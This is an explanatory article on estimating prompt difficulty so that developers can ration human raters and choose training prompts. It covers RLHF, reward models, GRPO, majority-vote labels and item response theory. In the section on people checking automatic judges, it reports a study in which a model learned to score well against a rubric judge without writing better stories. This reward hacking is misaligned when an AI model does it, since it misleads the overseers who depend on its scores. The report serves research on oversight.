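# Estimating prompt difficulty to allocate human oversight in model training

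## What prompt difficulty means and why human effort is rationed

A prompt is the input to an AI model, such as a question, an instruction, or a document with a request attached. Prompt difficulty is the chance of a mistake, whether by the model answering the prompt, a person attempting the same task, or a person judging the model's answer. Developers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding agents, estimate difficulty because their models produce far more answers during training and testing than people could read. The estimates help developers decide which prompts people should spend time on, and how much.

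### Where people enter training and evaluation

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to do what users ask. OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. The contractors wrote demonstrations, examples of the answer they would want to see, for about 13,000 prompts. They then acted as raters, people who score or compare a model's answers, and ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The last stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

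A reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a score, made that last stage possible. Developers fit it to the raters' comparisons, usually so that applying a logistic function to the difference between two answers' scores gives the probability that a rater prefers the first. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answers more probable and low-scoring kinds less probable. No rater looks at these answers. If the raters tended to prefer long answers, for example, the scores now favor them too.

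For some tasks a program can compare the model's answer with an answer key, so scoring takes almost no effort. But people still have to make the key, which can be slow. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) built a set of Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to one word. Automatic filters cut 97,707 Wikipedia pages to 2,087 candidates. One curator reviewed these by hand, discussing the doubtful cases with a second, and kept 222. Even then, seven puzzles had a second defensible answer, which the two researchers noticed only when they studied the models' supposed errors.

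Most professional work has no answer key, so developers pay people to write rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer must contain. An automatic judge (a model that scores answers in place of a human rater) can then mark answers against the rubric. A Chinese-language feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows a writer who joined several hundred people on such a project. They made up questions that a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. Rubrics can also help where an answer key exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, reports work in which rubrics penalise faulty steps in a mathematical argument that still reaches the right number.

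Finally, people check the automatic judges. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on short fiction against a fixed rubric. The reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its own untrained version showed no consistent improvement. The model had learned to score well with the judge without writing better stories, a failure known as reward hacking, and nobody could have seen this from the reward alone. The researchers therefore used human readers to test their own method, which introduces the rubric's criteria one after another. The readers preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time.

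According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than US$4 million a day, or more than US$130 each. At these rates, a developer has good reason not to spend an expert's time on a prompt that the model always gets right.

### Three quantities under one name

"Difficulty" can mean three different chances of failure, each of which depends on which model or person answers the prompt or judges the answer. *Solving difficulty for a model* is the chance that a particular model fails to answer the prompt acceptably. Developers estimate it from the success rate, the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct or acceptable, so a success rate of 0.30 means a failure rate of 0.70. *Solving difficulty for people* is the same chance for a person from a stated group, such as native speakers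 of Dutch or practising nurses. *Judging difficulty* is the chance that a given rater misjudges an answer by accepting a bad one, rejecting a good one or preferring the worse of two.

Existing classifications do not always separate the difficulty of judging an answer from the difficulty of producing it. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (2026), for example, sorts the available signals by their source (human or model) and by whether they depend on the task. It treats disagreement among human annotators as the task-dependent human signal. That is reasonable when the label is the answer, as when a person marks a sentence as positive or negative, because solving and judging are then the same act. They are separate when a model writes a page of text and a person grades it.

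People and models can differ widely in which puzzles they solve. Nine native speakers tried the 200 Dutch test puzzles, with three human attempts at each, and 43 puzzles went unsolved. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of those 43. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the reverse in spelling-constrained word puzzles. People found words such as "data" and "papa" more than 80% of the time, while the models missed them more than 92% of the time, although the words were plainly in their vocabulary.

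Difficulty labels assigned by people in advance are a poor substitute for either measurement. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports results on a test of Indian financial regulation whose compilers marked questions easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of twelve models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimated difficulty for models with item response theory, which uses statistical models to infer an item's difficulty from many test-takers' answers, and found only weak correlations with most human measures. Several of those measures were experts' ratings or classifications of the skill a question requires, so the finding is more useful as evidence against relying on human opinion about difficulty than as evidence of how often people would fail. The word puzzles are better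 evidence of how often people fail because people attempted them, but they cover a narrow kind of task.

A problem can also be hard to solve even when its answer is easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture held that any polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant (a measure of local stretching) is a non-zero constant can be undone by another polynomial map. It had stood for decades when, in July 2026, the AI model Claude Fable helped to find a three-dimensional counterexample that fits in three lines. Terence Tao confirms it with a brief calculation in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points to the same place, so nothing can undo it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) give a machine-checked version, dated the same day as the announcement, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian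 Conjecture*. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives simpler examples, such as a sudoku, which takes much longer to solve than to check. Proofs that lack such a short test can be much harder to judge, and a two-hundred-page argument in prose may occupy referees for months.

Current models can quickly write a fluent summary of a long document, but checking whether it is faithful is often harder, because the rater has to go back to the document. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) describes a project in which two annotators checked every sentence of each summary, and the slowest part was finding the relevant passage in the source. For whole books, checking becomes prohibitively expensive. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) cites earlier work that paid US$200 to US$250 per book for ten hours of checking, not counting the time to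 read the book.

Motwani and colleagues propose a way to test whether judging is generally easier than solving. Let G be the average quality of a single answer from a model, and let V be the average quality of the answer the model picks as best from N of its own. A generation-verification gap exists if V − G is greater than zero for some N. On short fiction, they found such a gap in two small models from N = 2 onwards, and it widened with N and with model size. However, quality was judged by a stronger model, GPT-5.2, so the result shows that the small models could recognise what GPT-5.2 would prefer, not necessarily that they could recognise a good story. The experiment also tested models judging their own work, so it is little evidence about how easily a tired person can judge a long report.

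### Four example prompts

Four prompts, with invented success rates for an imaginary model, make the distinctions easier to handle.

| Prompt | Answer key | Model's success rate | What a rater has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: an arithmetic problem | Yes | 0.95 | Compare two numbers |
| B: a competition mathematics problem | Yes | 0.30 | Compare two numbers, or follow the whole argument |
| C: a summary of a long technical report | No | Unknown until somebody judges | Trace each claim back to the report |
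| D: a medical advice question | No | Unknown until somebody judges | Know the medicine |

A and B differ greatly in solving difficulty but, if only the final number matters, hardly at all in judging difficulty, because a program can check both answers. If the developer also cares whether the reasoning in B is sound, B becomes harder to judge, and a rater without mathematical training may be unable to judge it.

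C and D are both hard to judge, but for different reasons. The report contains everything needed to judge C, and a patient rater with some grasp of the subject will find it. Patience does not help a layperson judge D, because a confident answer that recommends the wrong dose reads much like one that recommends the right dose.

Because C and D have no answer key, developers can estimate the model's success rate only from a rater's verdicts, so the difficulty of judging affects the measured difficulty of solving. Suppose that a share p of the model's summaries is acceptable and that a rater errs with probability e in either direction. The rater will then accept a share p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, which is 0.74 when p = 0.9 and e = 0.2. A developer who took 0.74 for the success rate would conclude that the model has trouble summarizing the report, although about 70% of the rejected summaries are good.

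### The problem as the UK AI Security Institute states it

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has made human error of this sort a research topic. *Cognitive Science*, part of its research agenda, considers a case where the model knows more about the task than the people rating its answers. Each answer has a true quality that could be known in theory, even if nobody can see it immediately. Raters state their preferences, perhaps with a confidence level or help from weaker AI systems, and developers use these preferences to train the model. AISI asks how to design this process so that the model's outputs are good despite the raters' limits. The options it lists include giving confident raters more weight, pooling several raters' verdicts and letting raters confer first.

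The premise that raters know less already holds in the fact-checking task of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), where AI raters were more accurate than human raters. The best results came from using both and choosing between their verdicts based on the AI rater's confidence.

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision. People's judgements are biased and shift with context. They hold different values and dispute one another's. Their attention and throughput are limited. They reason poorly about what would have happened otherwise. They cannot verify work that exceeds their own expertise.

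Difficulty estimates help mainly when the obstacle is attention or expertise, as in prompts C and D. They can guide developers to assign more hours to the summary and a doctor to the medical question. They help much less with contested values. Two doctors may disagree about D because one of them puts more weight on the patient's independence, and it would be a mistake to treat this as rater error and collect more ratings until the disagreement disappears. Bias is a related problem, because adding raters averages out independent mistakes but not errors they all share. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* of "fuzzy" tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

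Even after the right rater is chosen, somebody has to decide how long the rater should spend. AISI treats this as an open question, but notes that the optimal policy is to make both very hard and very easy choices quickly, citing Masís, Chapman and colleagues (2023). *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* illustrates the point with a quiz that rewards each correct answer. A quiz taker does better by thinking about each question if the subject is familiar, and by guessing and moving on if it is wholly unfamiliar.

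The reasoning rests on the drift-diffusion model, in which a decision-maker gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold and then answers. Let A stand for the strength of the evidence per unit of time and z for the threshold. The error rate is 1/(1 + e^(2zA)) and the average decision time is z·tanh(zA). Suppose that a rater loses one minute between one item and the next and wants as many correct verdicts per hour as possible. The best thresholds then work out as follows:

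| Evidence per minute (A) | Best decision time | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (nearly hopeless) | 1.4 seconds | 48% |
| 3 (moderate) | 11 seconds | 16% |
| 100 (nearly obvious) | 1.6 seconds | 0.5% |

The exact number of seconds matters little for reading reports, but the peak in the middle matters because time is most useful where it can still change the verdict.

This advice needs two qualifications before anyone gives it to raters. The first is that a wrong answer in the quiz wastes only the time it took, whereas in training a verdict little better than a coin toss adds noise to the data, and the developer still pays the full price of a label. It is more useful to the developer if the rater quickly answers "I cannot tell" instead of guessing, because the item can then go to someone who knows more.

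The second concerns learning, the subject of the study by Masís and colleagues. They trained rats to tell two visual objects apart and found that the animals answered more slowly at first than they should have by the quiz logic. When the researchers forced seven rats to respond slowly and five to respond fast on a new pair of objects, the slow group learned faster, and its rate of reward overtook the fast group's halfway through the experiment. Other rats, shown invisible or almost invisible objects, slowed down briefly and then sped up, as if there were nothing to learn. A new rater might likewise benefit from taking time over hard items. But each rat got feedback on its choices, water for a correct one and a pause for a wrong one, while a rater of prompt C or D usually gets none.

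It is not known whether people divide their time sensibly when they judge AI answers. In *Integrated control of non-motor and motor efforts during perceptual decision-making*, a pilot study with 23 participants, people took a median of 662 milliseconds over hard visual choices and 588 over easy ones, with median accuracies of 65% and 100%. Slowing down on the hard choices was not obviously a mistake, because at 65% accuracy the evidence was still of some use. A rater who cannot follow a proof at all would be a more important case for oversight, but the experiment had no choices of that kind.

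## Measuring a model's success rate, and what it says about training value

The success rate of 0.30 for prompt B, the competition mathematics problem, is invented. To estimate the real rate, a developer gives the model the prompt K times, with the usual randomness in its choice of words, and counts the correct answers, c. The estimated success rate is c/K.

A second batch of K answers would usually give a slightly different estimate. If the answers are independent and the true success rate is p, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and p, is √(p(1 − p)/K). For prompt B and K = 10, this is √(0.3 × 0.7/10), or about 0.145. A 95% range, roughly two standard errors on either side of the estimate, runs from 0.02 to 0.58. Ten answers are enough to tell B from the easy arithmetic problem A, but not from a problem the model solves half the time. Halving the error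 takes four times as many answers, and a standard error of 0.05 would take 84 answers.

The standard error formula is misleading when every answer is wrong. After five failures in five tries, the estimated success rate is 0 and the formula gives a standard error of 0, which wrongly implies there is no uncertainty. A better method is to find which true success rates, p, are compatible with the failures. The probability of five straight failures is (1 − p)⁵, which drops to 5% only when p reaches about 0.45, so a prompt that the model solves nearly half the time can look impossible after five tries. Ten straight failures lower this limit on p to 0.26, and 128 lower it to 0.02.

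Errors of this size can change which prompts are classed as hard. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) studied 1,023 mathematics problems and a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and counted a problem as hard if the model's success rate was at most 0.1. They predicted how well two lists of hard problems would agree if each came from a separate batch of the model's answers, measuring agreement as the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on either. The predicted agreement was only 0.63 with 8 answers per problem and 0.73 with 16. Agreement of 0.80 takes about 40 answers per problem, and 0.90 would take about 242, although that last figure lies beyond the range they measured. The numbers would differ for another model or cut-off because they depend on how many problems have success rates close to the cut-off.

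Chakma and colleagues also found that pooling the answers works better than taking several votes. When they pooled 128 answers per problem, two lists of hard problems agreed at 0.88. When they split the same 128 answers into four rounds and kept only the problems that all four rounds marked as hard, agreement fell to 0.79.

### What a single try hides

Most benchmarks report the average result of single tries, which does not show whether a model fails a few prompts every time or many prompts occasionally. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases. Its 544 prompts are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four close variants, and 18 models answered each prompt six times. The paper uses the six answers to calculate the chance that one answer is right,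 that at least one of four is right, and that all four are right. Its strictest measure requires four right answers to each of the four variants in a family, sixteen in all.

| Model | One answer right | At least one of four right | All four right | All sixteen right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

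The first three figures for GPT-6.2 Astra are almost equal, so it gets nearly every prompt either right each time or wrong each time. Flash-Lite's figures for "at least one" and "all four" differ by 31 points, so it gets many prompts right on some tries and wrong on others, and the result of a single try on those prompts is partly luck. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure came from prompts with no right answers in six tries, and the rest from prompts with one to five.

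A benchmark average is also a poor estimate of the success rate on any one prompt. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a success rate of 0.978 on every prompt, it would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 70% of the time, rather than the 92.4% it actually achieves. Its failures are concentrated on a few prompts, and only repeated answers to each prompt can show which ones.

Even a well-measured success rate may not hold for a slightly different version of the prompt. Among the twelve best models, between 61% and 85% of the families of four prompt variants with any failure had failures on exactly one variant. A model's success rate is an even worse guide to what people find hard. Across 19 types of task, models tended to do best on the types that people found hardest (a rank correlation of −0.64).

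These results probably overstate how often models fail on easy prompts in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of several models had already failed. They also counted refusals as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score on the strictest measure by 4.4 points. Neither choice affects the comparison between one try and several.

### Prompts without an answer key

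No program can count correct answers for the summary (prompt C) or the medical question (prompt D), so a common substitute for the success rate is the mean reward. The model writes N answers, a reward model scores each one, and the scores are averaged. A prompt with a low average is treated as hard. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, applied this method to more than 61,000 prompts and found that ten answers per prompt gave nearly the same distribution of averages as twenty.

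More answers reduce the sampling error but not errors in the reward model. Xiao and colleagues scored the same prompts with a second reward model, trained on different data with a different method, and the two difficulty rankings correlated at about 0.72. Of the roughly 15,000 prompts in the hardest quarter of each ranking, about 9,400 appeared in both. That is far more than chance would give, but more than a third of the hardest prompts would change if the developer switched reward models. Both reward models were built on Llama 3 models, so part of their agreement may come from their shared origin.

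Ranking prompts by mean reward also requires caution because the raters compare answers to the same prompt. If the reward model added 5 points to every answer to prompt C and none to any answer to prompt D, it would predict the raters' choices equally well. The comparisons therefore do not determine whether C should score higher than D on average, which the difficulty ranking depends on. The correlation of 0.72 suggests that the mean rewards are not arbitrary in practice, but a low one could still indicate that the model answers badly, that the reward model scores this kind of prompt low whatever the answer, or both.

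Mean reward also has no natural zero. Unlike a success rate, it does not show what share of answers fail unless people have judged some of them to learn which scores correspond to acceptable answers.

### Why identical scores teach GRPO nothing

Developers measure success rates partly to choose training prompts, and which prompts are useful depends on the training method. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, compares several answers to the same prompt. The model writes a group of answers, often eight, and each receives a score, for example 1 if the final number is correct and 0 if not. GRPO converts each score into an advantage:

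advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. If two of eight answers to prompt B are correct, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (In practice, developers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) In both cases, generating the eight answers uses computing power, but their scores do not change the model.

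This also happens outside mathematics. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes how a model can refuse a harmful request eight times and earn the full reward each time, after which the request no longer contributes to training.

With right-or-wrong scores, a group of eight is mixed, and therefore useful, with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group of eight |
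|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 0.30 (prompt B) | 0.94 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 (prompt A) | 0.34 |

Under GRPO, the most useful prompts should be those that the model solves some of the time. The sampling error described earlier can lead a developer to discard such prompts. The model can fail all five attempts at a prompt with a true success rate of 0.45, and a developer who then discards it as unsolvable loses a prompt that would have given a mixed group 99% of the time.

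The balance of correct and incorrect answers within a mixed group also matters. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the size of a prompt's update is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores, which is 0.50 when four of eight answers are correct and 0.33 when only one is. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) concludes that GRPO therefore concentrates on half-solved prompts, so on a mostly hard set the easier prompts improve faster than the hardest ones.

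A mixed group does not guarantee that the model learns something worthwhile. If only one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, even if the answer was a lucky guess. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a model that answered a geometry problem with 40, without any reasoning, and received the full reward because 40 was correct. When the researchers trained a model on one such hard problem at a time, some improved its results on other problems, but many made them much worse, sometimes worse than before training.

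Models occasionally answer other hard prompts correctly but still improve very little on them. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) attributes this to flaws in how the model represents these problems internally. When Chakma and colleagues repeated the experiment, the model did improve on these problems, but at about a third of the rate for problems classed as learnable. A shortage of mixed groups cannot fully explain the difference, because 35 of the 156 problems had at least as many mixed groups as the average learnable problem, and the model still improved slowly on them.

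### The case for hard prompts

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) asked which prompts a developer should choose if the budget covers only a tenth of them. They worked mainly with three models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, and two sets of problems. GSM8K has 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems for training. Tracking Shuffled Objects, which had 125 problems available for training, tests whether a model can work out where seven objects end up after a series of swaps. Before training, each model answered every GSM8K problem five times and every object problem ten times. The researchers then picked four subsets of 10%: the problems with the lowest success rates, those with the highest, those around the median, and a random selection. They trained each model on each subset with GRPO for 1,000 steps, sampling eight answers per prompt.

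The table shows the change in test accuracy in percentage points.

| Problems | Model | Easiest | Medium | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K | Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Shuffled Objects | Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | 13.6 | −1.6 |
| Shuffled Objects | Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
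| Shuffled Objects | Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 28.8 |

Training on the hardest tenth produced the largest gain in all six rows. (The abstract gives 47% as the largest gain, but the largest in these results is 39.4 points.) To explain the pattern, the researchers calculated a "learnable percentage", the share of training steps in which the group's scores were not all the same. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, it was 3.7% with the easiest problems and 34.1% with the hardest. Across all models and subsets, the learnable percentage accounted for about two thirds of the variation in gains (R² = 0.66). This fits the arithmetic of mixed groups well, since the models soon solved the easy problems every time and learned nothing from almost every step after that.

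The results are stronger evidence against training on easy prompts than for training on the hardest ones. On GSM8K, the hardest tenth beat a random tenth by 4.7, 4.6 and 1.1 points, a modest gain for the work of answering 7,473 problems five times each. The margins were larger on Shuffled Objects, but a tenth of that training set is only twelve problems. On AIME 2025, a much harder competition, only the model trained on hard problems beat the untrained model. It scored 40.0% against 33.3%, a difference of one question on a 15-question test.

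Qwen3-14B gained 39.4 points on GSM8K, so it must have started at 60.6% or lower, which is low for a model of its size on grade-school problems. Some of the gain may have come from learning to give the final number in a form that the scoring program could read. Such training would still need mixed groups, but it would be weaker evidence about which prompts teach a model to reason.

"Hardest" is also relative here. It means the tenth of problems with the lowest success rates for a fairly capable model, which could still solve many of them. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* instead classed a problem as hard if the model failed all eight attempts. Under GRPO, those problems were the least useful and problems of medium difficulty the most useful, and training on easy and medium problems together beat training on the full set. The two findings are compatible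 if the best problems for training are those the model solves occasionally.

### The case for easy prompts, and for a mixture

Xiao and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a different kind of training. In self-play preference optimization, the model writes several answers to a prompt (five in this study), and a reward model picks the best and the worst. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model to make the best answer more probable relative to the worst. They used general chatbot requests as prompts and measured difficulty by the mean reward.

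The researchers trained two models, Tulu-3-8B-SFT and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on the easiest 30% of prompts, on a random 30% and on the full set. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, where an automatic judge compares each answer with one from a reference model. After a correction for answer length, Tulu won 38.9% of comparisons when trained on the easiest prompts, 33.5% with random ones and 34.4% with all of them. The figures for Mistral were 31.4%, 27.9% and 29.2%. When the researchers divided the prompts into quarters by difficulty, results improved steadily from the hardest quarter to the easiest.

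It is clearer that training on easy prompts helps than how much it helps. Xiao and colleagues tried several shares of easy prompts and found that 30% worked best on AlpacaEval 2, which is also the test where they report the largest gains. On a second test, Arena-Hard, training on the easiest 30% beat training on the full set by only 1.3 points for Tulu and 1.9 for Mistral.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* casts doubt on both recommendations. The researchers used their item response theory estimates to sort the questions in six datasets into ten bins by difficulty. They trained seven models on one bin at a time and tested them on the others. The gains were largest in neighbouring bins and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and in some cases the trained model did worse than the untrained one. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest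 questions reduced accuracy on the easy ones. GSM8K was a partial exception, since gains spread moderately far from the training bin in the Qwen2.5 models, though not in the Llama models.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, so they do not directly contradict Pikus and colleagues. But the GSM8K results leave open whether accuracy improved at every difficulty level, because accuracy on the whole test can rise while accuracy on the easiest or hardest questions falls. A developer who selects training prompts from one end of the difficulty scale should therefore test the model at every level.

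### Does the type of reward explain the conflict?

The type of reward probably explains part of the difference. In the experiments by Pikus and colleagues, a program compared each answer with a key, so easy problems soon produced groups of identical scores and stopped contributing to training. This is unlikely with a reward model, whose scores are decimal numbers that almost never tie. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, every prompt yielded a best and a worst answer, however close in quality, so easy prompts kept contributing, as did hard prompts whose five answers were all bad.

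The same difference appears if a developer uses GRPO with a reward model. Suppose that four summaries of prompt C score 2.00 and four score 2.02. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of −1 and +1, as if four summaries were wrong and four were right. If the gap of 0.02 is only noise in the reward model, the developer is training on noise. So with a reward model, a group with unequal scores may still provide no useful training signal.

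Xiao and colleagues tested whether hard prompts did badly under DPO because the best of five bad answers is still bad. They chose the preferred answer from 20 samples instead of five, and separately took it from a larger model, Llama-3-70B. Neither change improved on ordinary training with the full set. They conclude that the model's capacity sets the limit. Another possible explanation is that the reward model misjudges answers to hard prompts more often, which choosing among 20 answers with the same reward model would not correct.

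The model's capability seems to matter at least as much as the reward. Both studies included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and for this model most of the conflict between them disappears. With GRPO on GSM8K, it gained 36.5 points from the easiest problems and 40.3 from the hardest, although the learnable percentage was 21% for the easiest and 55% for the hardest. With DPO, it won 34.3% of comparisons after training on the hardest quarter of prompts and 34.8% after training on easier ones. A plausible explanation is that prompts help most when they are neither hopeless nor trivial for the model being trained. This may have been true of the hardest tenth of GSM8K for Qwen3-14B and of the easier chatbot prompts for Tulu. Mean reward cannot confirm this for Tulu, because it does not show how often the model's answers were acceptable.

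The two studies also differ in training method, subject matter and final test, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. A cleaner experiment would train the same model with GRPO twice on the same problems, once with scores from an answer key and once with scores from a reward model. Until someone runs it, the advice to train on the hardest prompts applies only to tasks with a reliable answer key and a model that sometimes solves even the hard problems.

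### Measuring success requires the answers

Pikus and colleagues offer their advice to developers who cannot afford to annotate everything. Yet to find the hardest tenth of GSM8K, they had to score answers to all 7,473 problems, using the answer key that comes with the dataset. A developer without a key would have to buy 7,473 correct answers to train on 747 of them, so the method would save training time but no annotation money. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) makes the same objection to selection by success rate in general, and *DE-Venus* (2026), which offers such selection as one of its options, acknowledges that it requires verified answers for every candidate. The problem is worse for prompt D, where a doctor would have to judge ten answers to estimate a success rate from them.

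Without an answer key, the simplest method is to measure how far the model's answers agree with one another. The developer samples several answers, finds the most common one and treats its share as a sign of how likely the model is to be right. But agreement only measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. Suppose that three of ten answers to prompt B are correct, a success rate of 0.30. If the other seven all give the same wrong number, agreement is 0.7 and the most common answer is wrong. If those seven give seven different numbers, agreement is only 0.3, but the most common answer is right.

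Agreement among a model's answers is least trustworthy on difficult questions, which are often the ones a developer wants to find. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rose sharply with difficulty. Sampling more answers does not help, because it only makes the developer more certain of which answer the model gives most often.

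Some developers go further and train on the majority answer as if it were correct. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this with three Qwen3 models on mathematics in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. Performance rose at first, then collapsed as the majority answers became less accurate. Training stayed stable when the researchers left out prompts whose majority answer was wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a small model trained this way on competition problems ended up giving almost the same answer every time while its accuracy fell to zero. Judged by agreement, the problems would have seemed to become easy.

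Wilson (2026), however, found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that updates from majority answers pointed in almost the same direction as updates from the true answers in five models. The errors on different prompts pushed the model in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out over a batch. This may explain why training on majority answers often works for a while. It does not make agreement a good measure of difficulty, because a developer deciding where to send an expert needs to be right about each prompt, and the errors cancel only across many prompts.

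Chakma and colleagues found a similar contrast for noisy success rates. They compared two ways of removing hard problems, which discarded 5% and 28% of the usable training signal. The resulting models differed by less than one point of accuracy, although the experiment was too small to rule out a difference of that size. Difficulty estimates too rough to judge single prompts may therefore be good enough to choose a large training set.

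Other substitutes are based on the model's internal signals. *Smart Picks in the Dark* compared several of them by sorting problems from most to least certain and checking the true success rate in each fifth. Measures based on the model's internal representations separated the groups poorly, with success rates of about 60% at the certain end and 40% at the uncertain end. Measures based on word probabilities did better, but the most uncertain fifth had a higher success rate than the second most uncertain. The paper's own measure counts how often the model drops one line of reasoning and starts another, as detected from its attention patterns. The researchers get answers for a small sample of problems to see how this count relates to accuracy. Annotators then answer the problems with the highest counts, those in the middle are used for training without answers, and the rest are dropped. A model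 trained this way, with answers for 29.3% of the problems, did better than one trained with answers for all of them.

Wang and colleagues likewise obtain some answer keys and use them to predict where further keys would be most valuable. They value a key by how much it would change the advantages that GRPO calculates. They can't compute this change before they have the key, so they train a small classifier to predict it from features such as how the sampled answers cluster and how long they are. With keys for 20% of the prompts, their method came much closer to fully supervised training than majority answers alone did.

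Both methods reduce the circularity but don't remove it, and both were tested on tasks where two answers can be compared automatically. Two good summaries of the same report will not match word for word, so for prompt C, even counting agreement requires a person or another model to decide which summaries make the same claims.

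## Calibrating difficulty across many models with item response theory

One model's success rate of 0.30 on prompt B does not predict how a different model will do on it. Averaging over many models helps only a little, because the average depends on which models are included. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, argue that an item's difficulty should reflect both how many models fail it and how capable those models are. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for testing people, achieves this by estimating every test-taker's ability and every item's difficulty together from a table of right and wrong answers. Here the test-takers are AI models and the items are prompts. Calibration means estimating the items' properties from such a table.

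### The Rasch model and the two-parameter model

The simplest version, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if it is one unit lower, 27%.

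The formula can also be inverted to get θ − b from a success rate. A success rate of 0.30 on prompt B means that θ − b = ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.85, and 0.95 on the arithmetic problem A means that θ − b = 2.94. B is therefore 3.79 units harder than A. Under the Rasch model this difference is the same for all test-takers, so we can predict, without testing it on B, that a weaker model that solves A half the time should solve B about 2% of the time. The prediction could still be wrong, for example if the weaker model had trained heavily on competition problems but often made arithmetic mistakes.

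Birnbaum's two-parameter model of 1968 adds a discrimination, a, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

The table shows two items that both have b = 2.

| Ability (θ) | Chance of success at a = 1 | Chance of success at a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

A model of ability 1 does worse on the item with a = 2, while a model of ability 3 does better on it. So when discriminations differ, no single ranking from easy to hard holds for every model. To find out how hard the prompts are for one model, a developer should calculate P at that model's ability rather than sort the prompts by b. Two models with the same accuracy can also receive different abilities if they miss items with different discriminations (*Position*, 2025).

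For multiple-choice questions, researchers often add a floor c for lucky guesses, and sometimes a ceiling d for items that even the strongest models miss. The probability of a correct answer is then P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b)). With four options, a floor of 0.25 and no ceiling (d = 1), the 0.27 in the table becomes 0.45.

### What a difficulty of 2 means

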